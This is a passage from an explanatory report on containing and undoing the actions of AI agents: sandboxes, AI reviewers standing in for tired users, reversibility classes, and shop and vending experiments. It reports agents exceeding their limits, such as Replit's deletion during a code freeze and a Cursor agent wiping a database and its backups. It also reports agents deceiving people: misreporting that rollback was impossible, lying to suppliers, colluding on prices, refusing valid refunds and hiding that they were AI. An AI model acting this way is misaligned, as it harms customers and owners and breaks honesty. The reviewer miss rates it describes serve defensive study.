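METR gives a further reason for the same arrangement in Hawk. The sandbox doesn't need the key to the model or a connection to the model's servers, so the agent can't steal the key or misuse the connection. Testers can also change the environment without changing the model.

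The separation depends on how testers write their tools. A tool's own code runs outside the sandbox with the rest of Inspect, and only the work it passes to the sandbox runs inside. A web search tool, for example, can still reach the internet when the container has no network connection. Testers can also give the container internet access by accident. Inspect's standard settings file blocks access, but a custom file replaces it, so the container can connect unless the new file also blocks access.

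An agent may learn a lot even with restricted outside access. AISI blocked all outside access except a route to language models, but an agent still worked out the institute's name and the operator's full name. AISI also expects that a future agent might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and is considering how to prevent this.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these layers differently in three products, depending mainly on what the agent needs to reach and how well the user can judge its actions.

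In Claude's chat service, the agent runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container runs on gVisor, and its files last for one session. The agent can't touch the user's computer, so the user has nothing to supervise. The main concern is protecting Anthropic's systems and keeping customers separate from one another. The agent is less useful without a lasting workspace or access to the user's own files.

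Claude Code has that access. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. Programmers can usually tell what a command will do, but within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests (*approval fatigue*), as their approval rate of about 93% suggests. Anthropic then added the process restrictions described above, so that the agent could act inside them without asking. Permission prompts in the company's own use fell by 84%.

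Cowork is for office workers, who may not know whether a command is safe. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access only to a folder the user chooses. The user can also make the folder read-only or prevent the agent from deleting anything in it.

In the original version of Cowork, the program that manages the agent's steps ran inside the virtual machine, while Inspect runs its equivalent outside the sandbox. Anthropic put the program inside so that nothing outside could grant exceptions. Claude Code does have an outside program that can grant them, and a persuasive instruction or a tired user can lead it to grant one it shouldn't. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the managing program outside and left only the running of code inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal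 because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the code can reach.

### Can software replace a tired reviewer?

Anthropic has also given Claude Code an "auto mode", in which another AI model reviews risky actions instead of the user. In Anthropic's first evaluation, the reviewer caught about 83% of actions that went further than the user had authorised, but this was based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. It blocked just 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, someone who had asked the agent to "clean up" some work might not have expected it to erase the history of changes.

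Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment comparing the reviewer with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of requests for individual actions, yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. People may review an agent better when it asks them a few substantial questions.

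Auto mode may do much worse in less favourable conditions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on routine maintenance jobs, such as cancelling a task or deleting old files. The reviewer failed to stop 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. This account is second-hand, and an AI model did much of the labelling, so the exact rate is uncertain. The failures are partly explained by the fact that 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the reviewing model, because Claude Code allows some kinds of action without review, including changes to files inside the project.

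A reviewer can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the project's source code. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested it. The researchers then tried running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a report of what had changed, which was enough evidence to block it. The trial run added about 0.5 seconds to a command the reviewer allowed and 1.5 seconds to one it blocked. Trial runs work well for changes to files, but they can't show how a customer will respond to an email.

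The boundary has to contain whatever a reviewer misses. At Anthropic, the standard parts of the boundary have held up better than the custom ones. gVisor and the software behind Anthropic's virtual machines had withstood years of attacks before anyone used them for agents. Anthropic itself wrote the filter that let Cowork's files out and the part of Claude Code that read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. The second mistake led to three reported security flaws, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

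Developers can't avoid custom parts altogether. No standard product tracks which Anthropic account belongs to which session, and the repair to Cowork's filter was another custom component. But developers can keep such parts small and test them hardest. METR's platform doesn't yet check its own isolation automatically, so METR asks testers to inspect the final network settings before a sensitive run. Trying a forbidden connection and confirming that it fails would be safer still.

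### The refund agent's boundary

For the capped trial with real customers, the shop could set the following limits.

| Access granted | Limit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Only the order in the current case | The agent misreads the order |
| Change records | Only the refund status, with every change logged | An order shows the wrong status until staff notice |
| Pay refunds | £50 per case, £500 per day, and only to the card that paid | Up to ten wrong £50 refunds a day, or a valid claim refused |
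| Email customers | One reply per case, only to the address on the order | A false promise or a rude reply, which nobody can recall |
| Contact the payment provider | Through a relay that holds the key and permits only refunds | A flaw in the relay, which the shop wrote itself |

The last row applies the lesson of Cowork's allowlist. A payment provider may offer many functions at the same address, including sending money to a new account. If the shop allowed that address and gave the agent the key, the agent could use all of those functions.

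The limits also have to work together. The agent sees one order at a time and can write only to the customer who placed it, which prevents most leaks of one customer's details to another. But it could still repeat details it remembers from an earlier order unless the shop clears its memory after each one.

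## Which agent actions can be undone, and how?

Even within its limits, the refund agent can still make up to ten bad payments a day and send an email it shouldn't. How much of the damage staff can repair depends on the kind of action and on what someone saved beforehand.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is *restorable* if a second action can return the affected system to exactly its earlier state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write the condition as

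exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out an action *a* and then its inverse *a⁻¹* leaves the state unchanged. Creating a file and then deleting it meets the condition. So does marking an order as refunded and then changing it back, provided that something recorded the old status.

An action is *compensable* if it cannot be exactly undone but a further step, a *compensating action*, can produce an acceptable result. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel it for a fee. An action is *irreversible* if neither restoration nor compensation can remove its effects, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

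Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter test for restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A log of old values provides the record, but it doesn't grant permission to write those values back or prevent a customer from reading the new ones.

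Compensable actions are harder to distinguish from irreversible ones. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists external mail and payments among the few operations that nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi treat any content deliberately delivered to an outsider as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. Whether a correction is enough depends on the email. If the refund agent promises a customer £50 and pays £40, an apology and another £10 repair most of the harm. If it sends her another customer's address, no later message can undo the disclosure. Testers can't know in advance which kind of email the agent will write, so they should classify the email tool by the most harmful email it can send.

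Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's tools that either only read or have an exact inverse. The refund agent's tools for reading orders and changing records qualify, but its tools for paying refunds and sending emails don't, so its ratio is 0.5. They argue that a low ratio makes it hard to change course midway however capable the agent is, because even an agent that plans better can't unsend an email. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent that sends one email a month gets the same score as one that sends a thousand a day.

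### The agent's memory and the outside world

An agent's working memory is text made up of its instructions, the results of its tool calls and its own notes. Developers can always roll this memory back by deleting everything after an earlier point. Zhai and colleagues distinguish it from the state of the world, which developers can roll back only in part.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Task-State Governance*, writing that "a checkpoint is not time travel". They built an interface for agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. The interface cannot rewind those apps, so it marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and offers only the recovery steps that the apps support. In a study, 37 participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with this interface than with a chat window. They all saw replayed runs with the same outcomes,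 so the study measured confidence rather than actual recovery.

Rolling back only the agent's memory can make things worse. If staff return the refund agent to a point just before it paid £40, the customer keeps the money but the agent has no record of the payment and may well pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent restored to a checkpoint saved before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, but never repeated it without a restore.

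A lost message can cause the same mistake even without a rollback. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a payment provider that charges a customer but whose reply never reaches the agent. The agent sees only a timeout, and retrying would charge the customer twice. The benchmark pairs 36 ordinary workflows with 36 faults of this sort, because an agent that completes a task when everything works may still handle an interruption badly.

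Whether repeating an action does harm depends on the action. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a *blind write*, which sets a value regardless of the old one, from a *read-modify-write*, which uses the old value to set the new one. Marking an order as refunded a second time changes nothing, but paying a £40 refund a second time costs the shop another £40. The shop can prevent this by having the payment system accept only one refund per case number. The case number should come from the shop's own records, since a restored agent might give the repeated payment a new reference.

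Staff can also make the opposite mistake of restoring the records but not the agent's memory. The memory then lists cases as finished when they are open again. Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and describes rollback as the rarest capability for managing that information.

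### Saving the state before the agent acts

The simplest way to undo an agent's actions is to restore a snapshot taken before it started. This works well for a self-hosted copy of the shop because testers don't need to know what the agent did. In the real shop, customers and staff change the same records while the agent works, so restoring a snapshot would erase their changes too.

Suppose the shop's accounts show £1,000 and the agent wrongly refunds a customer £40, leaving £960. Another customer then pays £100 for a toaster, bringing the total to £1,060. If staff restore the morning's snapshot, the accounts show £1,000 again, but they no longer include the toaster payment, and the first customer still has the £40. If staff instead recover the £40 and record it as a new entry, the accounts correctly show £1,100.

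The inverse condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nothing happens between the action and its reversal. Let *s* be the original state, *a* the agent's action and *b* something another person does later. Staff want the state *b(s)*, in which only the other person acted. The snapshot gives them *s*. An inverse gives them

a⁻¹(b(a(s))),

which equals *b(s)* only if the inverse removes the agent's change without disturbing the other person's. Adding £40 back does that. Putting back an old version of a page that someone has since rewritten does not.

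Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A cautious rule, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, preserved that work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the other person's change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

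They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the obvious way to undo the agent's action, deleting the table, also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a before-and-after check would have reported a successful recovery. In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a command meant to undo the agent's last change removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. These were small local tests with edits made one after another, so they don't cover two people writing at the same time.

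Developers can reduce the problem by saving only what a particular call is about to change. CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues designed for several agents working on the same system, builds this into each tool in three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs just before the action and saves whatever a reversal would need. Before an agent deletes a database, this part copies its structure and all its rows.
2. *Exec* carries out the action.
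3. *Reverse* is a ready-made script that puts back what *prepare* saved.

The tool's builder has to write the reversal in advance because the deletion destroys the information needed to undo it. CoAgent discards the saved copies once the agent's session commits, so it can't undo changes after that.

CoAgent handles later writers by setting the agents' order before they start. If an agent makes its change after agents that should have followed it, the system may undo their changes, newest first, then apply the late change and reapply the others. On ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and finished 1.4 times as fast. Agents with no coordination satisfied both tasks in 13% of trials.

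In another experiment, on a cluster of servers, a second agent built tools as the first agent needed them. Twelve of these tools changed something, and each had a working script to reverse the change. This suggests that actions in server administration can often be reversed, because most of them change a setting that software can save first. Fewer of a shop's dealings with its customers can be reversed this way.

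### Compensating in reverse order

Garcia-Molina and Salem described a method in 1987 for long database operations that can't simply lock everything until they finish. They called it a *saga*. A developer splits the work into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step k + 1 fails, the system runs

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁.

A saga undoes completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, then a hotel, and then can't get a car. A saga would cancel the hotel first and then the flight.

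Sagas are hard to apply to agents because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the recovery plan beforehand. RAC works out the plan from a log. A program outside the model records each tool call with its inputs and result. If a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it goes through the log from the latest action to the earliest and undoes each action with its compensating tool. It fills in the details from the recorded results, such as the booking reference needed for a cancellation. It then tells the agent what it undid, so that the agent's memory matches the state of the world.

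Developers can list the compensating tools themselves, or a tool's makers can name its compensating tool in the description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to look for one. If that fails, RAC assumes the tool has no side effects. This default is dangerous for the refund agent, because RAC would skip an email with no known compensation as if it had changed nothing. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unknown tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but fails more safely.

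Perera and colleagues tested RAC on a group booking in which the third of three flight bookings always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the saga in advance, succeeded in one of three, and ordinary agents succeeded in none, even when given instructions on how to recover. RAC failed all three runs when the researchers switched to the more advanced GPT-5.4. The ranking is uncertain with so few runs, but the failures are a reason to test compensation as thoroughly as the task.

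STRATUS, a system whose agents repair faults in cloud services, uses a separate agent to undo failed repairs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair and keeps a stack of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the fault then determines whether the repair stands. If it doesn't, the undo agent works back through the stack to the checkpoint, leaving the system no worse off than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. This method protects only against harm that the score measures, so a repair that gets a website running again but deletes last month's records could stand.

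### Looking for a way back before acting

All of these methods act after a mistake. POLAR, which Kang and colleagues built for agents in customer service, looks for a recovery path before it allows a call. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. The entries fall into five tiers:

- an exact inverse;
- an inverse that works only under some condition;
- compensation with a loss, such as a cancellation fee;
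- irreversible use of something;
- an effect on the outside world.

Each step gets a score φ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry, and so does a conditional one if its condition holds. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and the last two tiers score zero. A sequence of steps is only as reversible as its weakest one:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step).

POLAR refuses a call if the score is below 0.80. For example, it would refuse a call with full confidence and a loss of 25%, which scores 0.75.

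Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three kinds of customer service, and it raised the average reward in only eight of the eighteen combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but lowered the average reward for five of the six in retail. For one of the stronger models, the average retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The rewards measured how well the agents completed their tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented. They do suggest a problem for the refund agent, because a strict rule against actions without a clean inverse would stop it from issuing refunds, which is its job.

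An agent can also prepare an action and leave it waiting. CoAgent does this with mail and payments, refusing to send them until all the agents ranked earlier have finished. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists pausing, deferring and passing the decision to a person among the alternatives to allowing or forbidding a call. The shop's staff can delete an email while it waits in a queue, which undoes the action completely. If a person has to approve every message, reviewer fatigue becomes a problem again. A fixed delay lets ordinary messages go out without a decision, but it only helps if someone notices the bad ones before they are sent.

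### Five classes for 536 tools

In their November 2026 paper, Waghmare and Sufi tried to label every tool with one of five classes, which a program could check before each call.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The saved state, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers | Act, then notify someone |
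| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone |

They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They labelled 333 of the tools R0. Of the 203 others, 115 (57%) were R4 and only 31 were R1. The protocol already lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but those marks don't show whether an action can be compensated for, so they can't distinguish a cancellable booking from a permanent deletion.

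An action's classification can depend on what the agent has already done. Reading an address and writing to a stranger are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the address first could leak it in the message. Once the agent has read data, the researchers' *session guard* therefore reclassifies as R4 any call that could send information out, unless every destination is on an allowlist.

To test the guard, the researchers checked where each rule would have paused an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 2,158 recorded runs. Testers had planted malicious instructions in some of the runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action that completed the attack. The session guard would have paused the agent in all 29. A simple rule that paused the agent at writes would have caught 18.

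All 11 extra cases depend on counting the opening of a web page as a possible way to send data out. If the guard treats it as ordinary reading, its total falls back to 18. The choice is defensible, since METR also warns that a request for a page can carry information. But the improvement came from recognising one particular leak, and a read/write rule that also paused web requests might do as well. The guard would also have asked for approval slightly more often over 1,209 harmless runs, 1,904 times compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Because these were recordings, nobody knows whether a person would have refused the 29 actions.

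The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and settled on a class for 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, but the reviewed ratings left only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement is about who might have seen a change before it was reversed. The review wasn't independent, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the 51% match as a measure of accuracy. Still, the gap suggests that a tool's developer can easily overestimate how much of its work is restorable.

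Even a careful label can be wrong for a particular case, because whether a tool call can be undone can depend on the browser and the page. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it to try to recover the text. With a plain text box, this worked in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. With an unsaved rich-text editor, it failed in all three.

### One day of refunds

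Suppose the refund agent handles twelve requests in a day. It rejects four and approves eight at £40 each, for a total of £320, which is within its £500 cap.

| Action | Times | Class | What staff can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | 12 | R0 | Nothing to undo |
| Mark an order as refunded | 8 | R1, until someone outside the shop sees or uses the new status | Write back the old status |
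| Pay a £40 refund | 8 | R2 while the provider can still cancel it, then R3 | Cancel it, or ask the customer to return the money |
| Email the customer | 12 | R4 | Send a correction |

A refund is usually the compensating action for a sale, but a mistaken refund is hard to compensate for because the money is now in somebody else's account. Restoring the old value after the status change also does not remove every effect if the customer can see the change on her account page or a supplier's system reacts to it.

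If the agent has to ask before every action in R2 or above, it interrupts staff for its eight payments and twelve emails, which are half of its 40 calls. If the shop treats the daily cap as an approved budget for payments that the provider can still cancel, staff only have to approve the twelve emails. They could manage that in a trial, but in a busy shop the agent would be little more than a drafting assistant.

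That evening, staff discover that the agent has misread the refund policy and paid three people whose purchases were too old to qualify. Restoring the morning's snapshot would erase the day's new orders, so they take the cases one at a time and undo the agent's steps in reverse order, writing to the customer, resetting the order's status and trying to recover the money. Resetting the status takes a few seconds. The payments have gone through, so staff can recover the £120 only if the customers return it, but the customers have an email saying the money is theirs and may have already spent it. The shop would probably let them keep it. Staff then save a copy of the agent's notes as evidence and delete the misreading from the original so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake tomorrow.

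The shop could have avoided most of this by holding payments and emails in a queue until five o'clock. Staff would have seen the three old purchases on one list and removed them before any money moved, but a customer who wrote in the morning would have to wait until evening for an answer.

### Two deleted databases

Two well-known accidents happened outside any planned test, and in both the owner got the data back. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming platform. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. In his own post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin instead credited the rollback feature, writing that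 the agent had claimed every version of the database was gone but "the rollback did work".

According to a description quoted in The Stack, that rollback returns the whole development environment to an earlier point, including the database, the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. This keeps the agent's memory consistent with the data, but it also erases any useful work the user has done since then. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code.

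PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database records that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. The agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This also deleted the volume's backups and disrupted work at the rental businesses that relied on PocketOS.

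PocketOS couldn't restore the data itself. On 27 April its founder, Jer Crane, announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway also broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before making a deletion final. During such a delay, the customer can cancel the deletion without having made a backup.

Lemkin could restore his database, but he nearly missed the option because the agent told him it didn't exist. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token could delete them along with the original data, so recovery depended on what another company happened to have kept. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the loss of Lemkin's database was close to R1, since he could restore it himself, while the PocketOS deletion was R3 at best. A shop that tests a refund agent should keep its backups behind a credential the agent doesn't have. Staff should also practise restoring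 them before the trial begins, so they never have to ask the agent whether it's possible.

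## What have agents done when given a business, a market or a mailbox?

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of vending machines, shops and a second-hand market, and have given others working email accounts. Most of these live tests have a simulated counterpart, and comparing the two shows which problems appeared only when real people were involved.

### A vending machine in software

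Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built the best-known simulated business. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), give an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charge it $2 a day. The agent finds products with a search engine, orders them by email and sets the prices. A second agent plays the worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score is its final net worth, including unsold stock at the wholesale price.

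Everyone the agent deals with is an imitation. When it writes to a wholesaler, OpenAI's model GPT-4o composes a reply using real information about that company. The customers are a formula. GPT-4o chooses each product's normal daily sales, a reference price and how strongly demand responds to price, and the simulator then calculates roughly

units sold = normal sales × price effect × day and month × weather × variety + random noise,

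up to the number in the machine. An agent that charges too much sells less, but no customer ever asks it for a discount.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and o3-mini with $907. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. Four of the nine models finished with less than the $500 they started with. Even Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and it finished its worst run with $476.

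In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, failed to fill the machine and announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when an agent's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not prevent them. None of this harmed anyone, and the testers could start the next run from the beginning.

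### The same job in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop there for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff bought things with real money and messaged the agent on Slack. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, though, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

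Claudius lost money running the shop. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After staff started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and it made its largest loss by buying cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them and gave some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

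In both tests, an agent acted on something that wasn't true. Sonnet 3.5 acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. Claudius then claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

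Only the office shop showed what happens when customers bargain, because the simulated customers couldn't. In the shop, Claudius also told customers for a time to send money to an account it had invented. The simulated agent never had to tell anyone where to pay, because the vending machine took the money itself.

Not every difference between the two tests can be attributed to real customers. The tests used different models, and Claudius also took special orders, which gave it more ways to fail. Its customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make it misbehave. Vending-Bench had five runs for each model but the office shop had only one, so nobody knows how much of the shop's loss was bad luck.

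### A better shopkeeper with the same weakness

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now collect payment before placing an order, but it could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

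Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, which acted as Claudius's manager, helped much less. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The refund agent's owner could make a similar mistake by having a second copy of the agent approve large refunds, or by measuring only one kind of concession.

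Customers could still persuade the agents to make bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff was now chief executive. People intervened each time before the decision became binding.

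These results can't show how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period. Anthropic writes that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved the accounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

The results were very different with a new group of customers. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom, and they persuaded it to give away its entire stock. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt, and Saporiti, in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, also describes the giveaway. A quiet third month with the same fifty customers could therefore mislead a shop's operators, who might learn more by inviting fifty new ones.

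Other office trials had similarly unusual customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales, all at AI companies or businesses close to the industry.

### Ruthless in simulation

Andon Labs used what it learned from the real machines to make its simulation harder. In the new version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and some suppliers try to cheat it. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, customers can also demand refunds, and the agent is warned that payments are irreversible. The agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance, which is now the only measure used to score it.

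Under these conditions, newer models made almost the opposite mistakes from Claudius. Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and, in its review of the year, listed this as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% price cut. The simulation suggests checking whether a refund agent turns away people with valid claims, as well as whether it pays everyone, which was the concern raised by the office shop.

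The real customers may have had little to do with this contrast. Opus 4.6 was newer than any model Anthropic named in its two reports, and the instructions given to Opus 4.6 put more weight on profit. Claudius also had to refuse colleagues who were chatting with it, whereas refusing a simulated customer had no social consequences. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give one model the same instructions in both settings.

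A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, gives several agents a vending machine each and lets them email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, explains how the first price agreement collapsed. The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

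Opus 5 broke the most agreements, with eleven breaches to Sol's two and Kimi's one, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It abandoned a deal with Kimi and didn't tell Kimi for a week. It set up a wholesale business that nobody had asked for and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints that warranted refunds. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

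Models also changed from one release to the next, and not always in the same direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, showed none of their deceptive conduct, and earned less. But the next model Andon Labs described, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, lied and colluded, although it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers encouraged it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an offence, but warns against reading too much into one test.

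Researchers have since simulated other kinds of shop. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including Merchant-Bench and StoreBench, which each model one online store; E-Commerce Bench, which models up to four stores that share a warehouse; and RetailBench, which models a supermarket. It points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded, and that some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. This is useful in cases like that of Opus 4.6, because the final balance includes refunds that the agent owed but didn't pay, so an agent that cheats its customers can score higher than an honest one.

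### A shop and a café with employees

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The lease committed the company to $270,000 in rent, far more than the agent's budget. An estimate of the possible loss from a trial should include the contracts signed to run it.

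The agent Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), an article on the Polish site Spider's Web that relays a New York Times report. Luna hired builders, interviewed applicants and wrote a staff handbook. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

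The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The trade blog *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reported total revenue of $2,000 from the shop's early trading. In September, Slashdot relayed a report by the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers during a visit and was still losing money.

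Managing employees raised questions that running vending machines had not. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. It explained to one applicant that it had no face only after the applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder first, and staff can't rely on a rule that their manager may forget and later enforce.

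Andon Labs had prepared for decisions of this kind by making the workers its own employees, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026), so Luna couldn't deprive anyone of wages by cancelling a shift. The company can therefore compensate for some of the agent's mistakes, which would otherwise fall on the people least able to afford them. Other employers might not be willing to pay for the same protection.

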